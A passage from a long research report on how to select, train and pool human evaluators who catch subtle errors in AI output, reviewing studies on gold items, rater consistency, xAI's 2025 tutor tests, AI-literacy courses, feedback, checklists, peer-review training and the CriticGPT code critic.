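Cheating is a problem for both entry tests and gold items. The participants in that experiment could not use calculators, search engines or chatbots. Their browser recorded when they switched tabs, hid the window or tried to take a screenshot, and the session ended after three such events. It also recorded less serious events, such as copying text or clicking away from the window. Seven of the 19 participants had at least one recorded event of either kind, though some of these may have been stray clicks.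 This kind of software cannot detect whether someone is using a phone.

Zhu and colleagues paid people between 60 and 100 yuan, depending mainly on their accuracy. This encourages effort but also gives people a reason to cheat. An evaluator who secretly asks another AI system for the verdict might do very well on gold items and still be of little use, because they would miss whatever that system misses. A laboratory can guard against this by including errors that the leading AI systems are known to miss.

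### Agreement scores and second review

Gold items are expensive because somebody has to establish the right answers, so many projects use agreement instead. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, describes agreement with other labelers and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening labelers. Agreement with experts is the better criterion because it does not penalise a labeler for finding an error that the others missed, provided that the experts have checked their own answers carefully.

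Agreement figures also depend on how a project keeps its records. For *Protection Is Not One Event*, two annotators read each paper, and a third settled any disagreement. In the published data, the first two are recorded as agreeing wherever the log contained no dispute, so any unlogged disagreement would count as agreement. Fifteen free-text fields had a perfect kappa of 1.00, but the researchers warn that this reflects how people entered the agreed text and is not an estimate of reliability.

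A second reviewer can correct individual mistakes as well as help measure quality. Hazra and colleagues gave each crowd item to three workers and took the majority view, and a senior researcher decided the 4.2% of cases in which all three disagreed. Three doctoral students handled the harder judgements about risk, and a second expert repeated 30% of that work. Rechecking a sample takes less work than doing everything twice. But a senior reviewer who sees only disputed items will not see the errors that everyone missed, and everyone is most likely to miss subtle errors.

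### Removing inconsistent raters

Repeated questions, which the CWS index relies on, are another way to check people without an answer key. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated and near-identical questions in two existing data sets. In one, PRISM, people had scored chatbot replies, and one person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

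In the other data set, PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where the same person had rated both requests in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other version 0.

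Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. Their detailed results are harder to interpret. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters from the full group, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half, and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from the full group, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew from the less consistent half.

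The paper does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If PluriHarms contains 150 requests, 17 changes would be about 11%. Adding the 11 changes from the other half gives 28, or about 18.7%, close to the published figure. But those 11 changes came from keeping the inconsistent raters and removing the consistent ones. Until the authors clarify the calculation, 17 requests is the safer figure.

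The filter also removed half of the raters, although the paper's discussion describes them as "only the most inconsistent annotators". Removing a random half would probably have changed some verdicts too, especially for requests with average ratings near 50. The simulation did not test this, so we cannot tell how many of the 17 changes resulted from removing inconsistent raters in particular.

The measure of inconsistency raises a more serious problem. It did not use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

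inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request about weapons and 20 to every request about privacy, whatever the details. This person's ratings don't vary within a theme, so their inconsistency is 0. Another rater reads each request closely and finds both harmless and dangerous ones in every theme. That person's inconsistency would be close to 1, which the paper treats as no better than random. The filter would keep the first rater and might remove the second, more careful one.

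The more consistent half of raters scored requests as more harmful by an average of 13 points. This may be because some of them were reacting to alarming topics, or because they had firmer and better-founded views. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whose ratings were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve the AI models trained on their labels.

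Among 97 raters, age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. These characteristics would therefore not help an employer screen applicants, and using some of them would be illegal in many places.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait, but their figures suggest that people did differ. After accounting for traits, the variance was 0.008 between raters and 0.036 between themes, with 0.026 remaining. Each rater had scores for about 23 themes, and averaging over them would reduce the remaining variance to about 0.001. The reliability of a rater's average would then be 0.008 ÷ 0.009, or nearly 0.9. This estimate is too optimistic, because the same request could belong to several themes, and it does not show that the differences would last for months. Still, a sample of someone's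 work may reveal differences that a questionnaire about their background cannot. Studies of peer reviewers reached a similar conclusion about job titles and training.

### Checking people against a model

Some projects now compare people's labels with those of an AI model. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which students in Manchester matched phrases in car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for that car. This work is much more routine than catching subtle errors, but the attempt to screen the students shows how a sensible rule can fail when there is too little data.

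The researchers decided in advance to flag an annotator only if their work agreed poorly with both the other annotators and the AI model, a sensible precaution because either comparison alone could be misleading. The rule flagged nobody, because there were so few comparisons between annotators. The 44 annotator accounts had produced more than 5,000 records, but more than one person had done the same task in only 108 cases. These yielded 118 comparisons between two people, or about six for each of the 40 accounts involved and none for the other four.

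Ventirozos and colleagues then removed two accounts because of their poor agreement with the model alone. One had a kappa of 0.23 over 24 records, and the other had a kappa of 0.03 over only six, compared with 0.64 between pairs of people. Kappas from so few records are very uncertain, but the decision is convincing because the researchers read all 30 records and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. In one case, an annotator matched "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

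After the researchers replaced the 30 records with the model's own labels, agreement between people and the model across the whole project rose from 0.687 to 0.693. The increase is not evidence that the labels improved, because removing the people who disagree most with a model always raises average agreement with it.

The same check would be risky for people whose job is to catch AI errors, because a strict rule could remove those who find mistakes the model overlooks. Low agreement is a good reason to have a person reread an annotator's work, as Ventirozos and colleagues did, but not to dismiss the annotator automatically. A project could test their original rule fairly by assigning every annotator the same 30 or 40 tasks from the start.

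Other researchers would rather replace the human raters with a model. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes people who labelled conversations by type of harm. Some chose a single category when several applied, and some flagged alarming wording without working through the written rules. The researchers thought better training would probably reduce the second problem, but the rules change often, and they considered it too expensive to retrain everyone each time. A model can keep up with these changes because it reads the current rules for every conversation.

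Their evidence that models are more consistent is thin in at least one category. For harassment, three people disagreed on 43.4 conversations per 1,000, and three AI models disagreed on 37.9. The test used 392 conversations, so the difference is about two conversations. Models can also agree on a wrong verdict, as Kohli's AI judges sometimes did. Models may be a reasonable choice for applying a detailed rulebook, but their agreement isn't evidence that they would catch each other's subtle errors.

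### Credentials and platform ratings

Hiring platforms filter out many applicants before they reach a test. Hazra and colleagues found their crowd workers through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They accepted only people with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, professional-level English, and an approval rate of at least 98% for past work on the site.

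Approval rates are an easy way to screen out people who submit nonsense, but they are a poor measure of skill at catching subtle errors, because a client who doesn't know about a missed error will approve the work. Someone could also have a perfect record on easy surveys without ever checking an argument. Even after all these filters, nine of the 33 workers failed the ten-item test, although some of the failures were probably bad luck.

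A degree is more relevant when the work requires the same knowledge. A physics graduate can check a physics answer that most people could not follow. But "a degree in science or engineering" covers people who have never studied the subject being checked, so a subject test would be more informative. Hazra and colleagues gave separate tests for mathematics, physics and chemistry.

### The xAI tests of September 2025

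Elon Musk's company xAI tested staff it already employed. Its largest team was made up of about 1,500 "AI tutors", who labelled and explained data for the chatbot Grok. On Thursday 11 September 2025, the company asked them to take a series of tests, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. It dismissed at least 500 of them the next night.

Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that some xAI employees had to stop their work and finish tests by Friday morning, and that the results would help determine their future roles. Diego Pasini, who had recently become head of the team, reportedly gave the instruction. The subjects included coding, finance, medicine and science. Other tests covered Grok's personality, safety work, audio and video, and one was titled "shitposters and doomscrollers".

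It is unclear whether the scores decided who left. In the dismissal email, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025), xAI gave a different reason: it would hire more specialists, and "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The company may have used the tests to decide which generalists could become specialists. It may also have chosen most of the people to dismiss before anyone took a test, since it had less than a day to mark the tests.

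The dismissed staff were to be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The following Monday, Pasini told the remaining staff that the layoffs were over, but the company then dismissed more people, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. xAI also promised data annotators a 10% pay rise.

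If xAI did use the scores, the timing would have made them less trustworthy. An employee with a free evening had an advantage over one with a sick child, and fear of losing a job may have affected some people more than others. Knowing medicine or finance helps people check answers on those subjects, but a knowledge test does not measure whether they will notice a mistake in an answer that looks right. xAI could have gotten better evidence by having specialists recheck a sample of the labels each employee had already produced for Grok.

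### Whether entry scores predict later work

Pass marks alone do not show whether screening helped. The accounts of the PRM800K, SafeTutors and error verifiability tests do not compare entry scores with accuracy in the later work, so they provide no direct evidence that the scores predict accuracy.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an entry test predicts later accuracy, because it measured how well people did after they passed one. The 19 participants judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's explanation. But people who failed the entry test did not take part, so we don't know whether they would have done worse. Everyone admitted had scored five or six out of six, which leaves almost no difference in entry scores to compare with later accuracy.

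OpenAI's mathematics project collected much better data for such a study. Each labeler had a score on 30 entry questions, and one who stayed for all ten rounds could have seen 100 or more gold problems. Under the assumptions in the table of entry tests, 100 gold problems would measure later accuracy with a reliability of about 0.85. If the entry test measured exactly the skill the work requires, the two scores would correlate at about 0.73. If true skill on the test correlated at only 0.6 with true skill at the work, the scores would correlate at about 0.44. Both correlations would be lower among admitted labelers, because OpenAI had already removed the lowest scorers.

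A laboratory could avoid this problem by admitting some applicants who failed. It might give paid trials to 20 people who passed a 30-question test and 20 who failed, without telling their supervisors who had passed, and have someone else check all the work before using it. If the test measured the right skill, those who passed would average about 81% on later gold items and those who failed about 69%. With 100 gold items per person, the standard error of that difference would be about three percentage points, so 40 people would be enough to show whether a test of this quality was working.

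## Trials of training, feedback and checklists

A screening test can only find people who already have the skill. If training could produce it, an employer could reject fewer applicants and improve its current evaluators. Researchers have tried general courses on how AI works and fails, practice with feedback, warnings, and procedures such as checklists.

After training, people may catch more errors only because they flag more of everything, including what is correct. A real gain may fade, as it partly did within months in the BMJ's trial of reviewer training. It may also apply only to errors like those in the lessons. Few trials checked for all three problems.

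### Courses on how AI works and fails

In the summer of 2025, a group led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered error-free advice to a randomly chosen half of the physicians and planted errors in the other half's advice on three of the six cases.

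| | Error-free advice | Faulty advice on three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the diagnostic score gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. After statistical adjustment, the second group scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the first. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so the averages understate the effect on the cases with faulty advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the second group scored about 62% on those cases, 23 points below the first group.

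Bad advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. But everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we cannot tell whether it helped. Finding out would take two more groups of physicians who had not taken it. If the results were as precise as in Lahore, such a trial would need roughly 240 physicians to show that training had halved a 14-point gap.

No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may also come from good advice helping the first group, rather than from bad advice doing harm. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so some physicians who avoided a planted error may never have seen it. The published standard deviations describe the spread between individual cases, so they don't show whether some physicians were consistently better than others at resisting faulty advice.

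In 2026 the same group reported a trial of 72 physicians in which a nudge raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. That is about half the gap in the first trial, although the figures come from different experiments. A nudge changes how people see a choice as they make it, so the gain may come from outside help rather than skill. To find out, researchers could remove the nudge after a few weeks and see whether the physicians who had worked with it still did better. The distinction may not matter to an employer who can build the nudge into every case, but physicians who rely on it could do no better than before when they use an AI tool without it.

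Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, did include an untrained group. They tested 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on AI two days earlier. In the workshop, pupils discussed common problems in AI answers and practised revising prompts on topics unrelated to the test. Everyone then solved six science problems with an AI chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, half of which left out information the chatbot needed.

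| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected an incomplete prompt | 33% | 49% |
| Rejected a complete prompt | 21% | 26% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row treats each rejection as a flag. The workshop seems to have raised both sensitivity and general readiness to reject, but the extra rise in rejections for incomplete prompts was not statistically significant. More encouragingly, after accepting an incomplete prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which suggests that they were better at recognising a poor answer.

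These pupils applied a general lesson to new material, but they took the test only two days after the workshop. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The task mostly involved noticing that an answer was incomplete. Clerc and colleagues left checking facts against outside sources out of both the workshop and the test, but an evaluator would need to do this to catch an invented finding in a literature summary.

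Pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict their behaviour. This is further evidence against using such questionnaires to choose evaluators, at least among teenagers.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then asked them to diagnose a case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did. The students therefore knew that the chatbot had changed their minds but didn't seem to know whether the change was an improvement. As in Lahore, there was no untrained group, so the study can't show how many bad changes, if any, the lecture prevented.

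### Practice with feedback

The evidence on feedback is clearer, although the best trials taught people to recognise AI-made material rather than errors in it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short texts. Each pair contained one continuation of the same original passage by a person and one by GPT-4o. About half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

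The feedback group identified the texts correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Simply being more suspicious of AI could not produce this gain, because every pair contained exactly one AI text. Only the feedback group improved during the session. Its odds of a correct answer increased by about 5% with each trial, which would take someone who started at 55% to about 74% by the 17th. The individual results were noisy, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half.

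Much of the benefit may have come from participants learning not to rely on a misleading cue. They tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when this assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high, which suggests that participants relied on the assumption less. Several people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they kept applying a mistaken rule, and nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern.

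Feedback also reduced misplaced confidence. Participants who received no feedback did worst when they were most confident, scoring below chance at the top of the seven-point confidence scale, while the most confident answers in the feedback group were usually right. Across the whole scale, however, the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group fell just short of statistical significance, so it is less certain that feedback made confidence a good guide to accuracy.

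An earlier experiment, by Clark and colleagues in 2021, had much less success with instruction alone. Before judging texts by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, participants received advice about useful cues, annotated examples, or pairs of labelled texts to compare. Only the training with examples had a significant effect, according to Milička and colleagues. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) reports that trained people were 55% accurate, while untrained people performed at chance. Continuous feedback may teach more than a lesson at the start, but the two experiments also differed in language, model and kind of text, so comparing them is weak evidence for this.

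The Czech participants practiced in a single session, on texts from one model. They could apply what they learned to new texts from that model, but nobody tested them a month later or on another model's writing, where one of the expert annotators described earlier had failed.

Ordinary AI users seldom get feedback this quickly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard to notice. In its first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each piece of advice. The researchers ran a second experiment without this feedback, expecting people to adjust less to how helpful the advice was. Gold items could give evaluators the missing feedback.

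### Training super-recognisers

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of selection and training in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. They tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 other people on faces from StyleGAN3. Before the test, some participants had a short lesson on flaws that image generators leave behind, such as badly drawn hair or a missing tooth, then practised with feedback on ten real and ten AI faces. The figures in the table come from Particle.news' *Five-Minute Training Improves Detection of AI-Generated Faces, Study Finds*.

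| AI faces identified | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Typical participants | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

Training raised scores by 20 points for typical participants and 23 for super-recognisers, which Gray and colleagues treat as similar gains. Super-recognisers led by about ten points before training, so a five-minute lesson made more difference than exceptional face memory, and trained typical participants did better than untrained super-recognisers. Trained super-recognisers did best. If error-catching worked the same way, an employer would get the best results by selecting good evaluators and then training them.

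Training improved performance in two versions of the experiment, one in which participants judged single faces and one in which they had to pick the AI face from a pair. General suspicion cannot help with pairs, so the gain was more than a greater readiness to call faces fake. But Gray and colleagues recruited new people for the trained groups instead of dividing one sample at random. In the single-face version, the untrained super-recognisers had scored higher than the trained ones on two of the face-recognition screening tests, which should have made the effect of training look smaller, if anything.

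Gray and colleagues think super-recognisers use cues other than these flaws, since they would probably have gained less from the lesson if they were already looking for the flaws. This could explain why the benefits of selection and training add up. The same could plausibly happen in error-checking, where an evaluator with deep domain expertise might still learn from a lesson on how AI models misreport sources.

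Earlier face-training experiments had smaller or less certain effects. Gray and colleagues report that in an experiment by Nightingale and Farid, a short lesson and feedback after every face raised accuracy by about ten points. In another experiment, Bray and colleagues gave people either labelled examples or advice about flaws, with or without reminders. Accuracy was about 60% in the trained groups and 51% in the untrained group, but the differences were not statistically significant. Because the gains were similar, the two studies don't establish that feedback works better than advice.

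The participants saw new faces in the test, but these came from the same generator as the training faces. A lesson about missing teeth becomes useless once generators draw teeth correctly. University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* lists how long the gain lasts as a question for future research.

### Training and mentoring peer reviewers

Reviewing scientific papers is similar to checking AI output, and the results of training reviewers are disappointing. In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) analysed five randomised trials of reviewer training, with 616 reviewers in total, and concluded that training did not improve the quality of reviews. In three of the trials, editors gave reviewers feedback on their work. The other two tested workshops, and the BMJ's trial also tested a self-teaching package.

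The number of reviewers makes this evidence against training look stronger than it is. The BMJ trial supplied 418 of the 616 reviewers, so the other four trials were small. Many reviewers also dropped out, and one of the feedback trials began with 150 reviewers but analysed only 22. Most importantly, the outcome was a rating of the whole review, which depends on qualities such as constructive comments as well as on error detection. The BMJ's reviewers found slightly more planted errors after training, and a rating scale could easily miss a gain of that size. Nor can a rating distinguish reviewers who detect more errors from those who only complain more.

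Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, tried more sustained practice by randomly assigning 78 trainee neurologists in the United States to review papers with or without a mentor. Each trainee was to review five papers over about a year, with ten planted errors in each, and mentors were to discuss the first four reviews with their trainees. On the final paper, the average review quality was 3.25 out of 5 with a mentor and 3.06 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Scores on a test of statistics and research methods fell in both groups.

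The mentored trainees nevertheless felt that they had learned more, rating the improvement in their understanding of research methods at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for the others. An employer who judged the course by participants' ratings would therefore have considered it a success.

However, the trial was a poor test of whether mentoring improves error-catching. Every paper contained ten known errors, but the researchers chose a knowledge test, questionnaires and a general quality rating as their outcomes instead of the number of errors found. Only 44 trainees reviewed the last paper. The mentored trainees who answered questions about their meetings had attended an average of 2.8 of the four planned, and had missed the others mostly because they were busy. Evaluators in a mentoring scheme could miss meetings for the same reason unless their employer sets aside time for them.

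### Telling people to be sceptical

Warnings are easy to add, and many chatbots display one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau tested whether a stronger warning would help. Their 131 participants sorted images in two sessions, with mock AI advice only in the second. The advice was usually about 90% accurate, but its accuracy fell in steps to 45% during the middle of the second session. Before that session, half the participants read an instruction to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The others read that the AI was very good, though it might make some errors, and that they should use it.

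| Change in sensitivity (d′) compared with working alone | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

Peters and Scharlau conclude that the sceptical instruction made performance worse, but the overall difference was tiny and its direction varied across the four versions of the experiment. The clearest effect was that sceptical participants benefited slightly less from good advice. There was only weak evidence that they resisted bad advice better.

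The sceptical instruction did not even make people noticeably more suspicious. They accepted 76.8% of the advice after it and 77.8% after the neutral one. Perhaps participants forgot the instruction after the first few dozen images, or the neutral version's mention of possible errors had already made the others careful. The experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one, so we can't tell from it what would happen with no warning.

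A general warning also leaves people to work out which pieces of advice are wrong. A more specific instruction could show them where to look.

### Telling people what to look for

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested more specific instructions in a follow-up to the experiment on missing input checks. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java that handled user registration and contained two planted vulnerabilities. The code could write users' private data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

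The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, and the other's had only the seven that applied to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities.

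| | Developers | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Also given 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Also given seven questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The last figure is 28 out of 41, which the paper misprints as 61%.) The instruction had a very large effect, and the checklists added little or nothing. Averaged over the two vulnerabilities, the detection rate was 12% without instructions and 54% in the other three groups, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

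The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from the checklists. With 41 developers in each group, the difference between the seven-question checklist and the instruction alone has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a checklist's benefit even if it helped one developer in five.

Lack of knowledge explains some of the remaining misses. Seven of the developers who received only the instruction and missed the password problem said they lacked the knowledge or experience to spot it. A checklist can point a reviewer to the right line, but a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is broken may still think the line is fine.

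The detection rates count only the two planted vulnerabilities, so they don't show whether the developers also raised more false alarms. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone remembered to consider security in their next review. As with the nudge in the Lahore group's second trial, the instruction may have changed people's behavior without improving their ability. But it takes so little effort that an employer could repeat it before every review.

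### What a reporting checklist adds

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested a reporting tool, COBPeer, that looks much more successful than the security checklists. COBPeer breaks each reporting requirement for a medical trial into specific details and has reviewers check whether each is present. The early-career researchers who used it first completed an online course in which they assessed extracts from published trials and received feedback on every answer. They judged an average of 6.39 of nine points correctly per paper, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers.

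The usual score is less impressive than it may seem. The published rates imply that about 39% of the points were inadequately reported, so someone who flagged no problems would have judged about 5.5 of the nine correctly. Total scores are therefore a poor measure of skill, and looking at the two types of problem separately is more informative. Eight of the points concerned missing details, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. The ninth was whether the paper's main outcome differed from the registered one.

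| | Tool: catch rate | Tool: false alarm rate | Tool: d′ | Usual review: catch rate | Usual review: false alarm rate | Usual review: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details | 86% | 39% | 1.4 | 20% | 23% | −0.1 |
| Changed main outcome | 61% | 23% | 1.0 | 11% | 2% | 0.8 |

For missing details, users of the tool were far better than the usual reviewers at telling inadequate reporting from adequate. For changed outcomes, the two groups differed mostly in how readily they flagged a problem. The usual reviewers rarely raised the issue, whether or not the outcome had changed. These figures rest on one judgement per paper, so the small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

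The usual reviewers had no reason to comment on every point, so the reporting tool's advantage may come mostly from giving people a specific job. In the security experiment, developers with a security checklist did far better than developers with no instructions, but those simply told to look for security problems did about as well as those with the checklist. Researchers could test this explanation by asking a third group to check the same nine points without the tool or the course.

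Each early-career researcher assessed only one paper, so the study cannot show whether they would have improved with practice or kept up the same standard. The tool covers only nine points, so the skill would probably not extend far beyond them.

Specific instructions may also have a drawback that neither study measured. Someone looking for security problems might overlook a mistake in a calculation. Braz and colleagues deliberately removed other flaws from their code, so their experiment could not show whether this happens. A new trial could plant several kinds of error and include some sound work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar mix to compare ways of making people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts. Three of its five tasks contained planted errors and two did not, so the researchers could count both missed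 errors and needless corrections.

When reviewers lack the necessary knowledge, bringing in someone who has it may work better. Bruce and colleagues also examined two trials in which a medical journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers. The final papers improved by 0.58 standard deviations on a quality scale, but reporting checklists had no clear effect in two other comparisons.

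## Skilled individuals compared with pooled reviewers and AI critics

An employer can also catch more errors by adding a second reviewer or by having an AI model check the work first. If either works well enough, finding unusually skilled people may not be worth the effort.

### Two ordinary reviewers or one good one

Suppose two reviewers each catch half the errors, and an error counts as caught if either of them flags it. If their misses are independent, they will both miss 25% of the errors (0.5 × 0.5) and together catch 75%. In the earlier hiring example, people in the top tenth on a 40-error test caught about 74%. Adding a second ordinary reviewer would therefore catch about as many errors as using the test to select one reviewer from the top tenth.

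This comparison overstates how many errors the pair catches, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the easier half of the errors and 20% of the harder half. Each catches 50% overall, but together they catch 96% of the easy errors and 36% of the hard ones, which is 66% overall. Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. The table is based on each person wrongly flagging 10% of sound items, independently of the others.

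| | Catch rate, independent misses | Catch rate, half the errors hard | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reviewer | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Two ordinary reviewers | 75% | 66% | 19% |
| Three ordinary reviewers | 88% | 74% | 27% |
| One selected reviewer | 74% | 74% | 10% |

When half the errors are hard, it takes three ordinary reviewers to match the selected reviewer, and they raise nearly three times as many false alarms. The employer also pays for a screening test once per applicant, but pays extra reviewers for every item they check.

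Real reviewers may overlap less than this. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the peer reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into individual criticisms. Only about 26% of one reviewer's criticisms matched a criticism in another's review of the same paper. This is encouraging for pooling. However, journals often pick reviewers with different specialties, and some of the criticisms were suggestions rather than reports of errors.

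### Small groups of good judges

Selecting and pooling also work together. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, used simulations and 90 existing data sets to compare ways of combining estimates, such as forecasts of the unemployment rate. The average estimate of about five knowledgeable judges was accurate in a wide range of settings and could beat both the whole crowd and its best member.

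Suppose 25 reviewers judge whether an item is flawed. Their accuracy averages 60%, the best five average 75%, and the best one is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of all 25 is right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of the best five about 90%. The five do better than the full group because it includes too many poor judges, and better than the best reviewer because they can outvote a member who is wrong. The best reviewer is also hard to identify, because luck usually contributes to the top score on a short test, and picking five people reduces the reliance on any one person's score.

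But a majority vote is a bad way to catch subtle errors. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting an error, a majority of five will flag it only 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 2% of the time. This may help explain why *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (Mirta Galesic and colleagues, 2016) found that groups of about five to seven tend to outperform larger ones on questions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. At least one of the five reviewers would flag the error 83% of the time, so it makes more sense to have someone check every flag than to take a vote.

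An employer who pools reviewers should also choose them by what each adds to the group. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) concludes that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the others. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen scored 1,233 forecasters by how much each contributed to the group's accuracy. Weighting forecasters by this score worked better than weighting them by their own accuracy. The equivalent score for a reviewer would be the number of confirmed errors the team would have missed without that person.

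### CriticGPT

The best-known comparison of paid reviewers with an AI critic is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could run a critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to check that the critic missed each bug at least once in three tries, but did not strictly enforce this.

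Contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular code libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs.

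The models may have outperformed the contractors partly because they flag problems more readily, since their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The main comparisons used only code with known bugs, so they don't measure the false alarm rate on bug-free code.

The result is also weak evidence about skilled reviewers. The contractors were a representative sample of those OpenAI used, and McAleese and colleagues thought it "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". They compared group results, which cannot show whether any individual contractor already outperformed the models.

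In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone but no more complete than the model's, and they contained fewer invented bugs than the model's. The contractors therefore helped mainly by judging the critic's claims rather than by finding bugs it had missed. Starting with a list of comments may have discouraged them from looking for more.

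OpenAI also ran the critic on training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its comments agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without the comments, a second contractor gave such a low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The critic drew attention to some real mistakes, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so someone still had to work out which ones were valid.

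Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running either one. Comments from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

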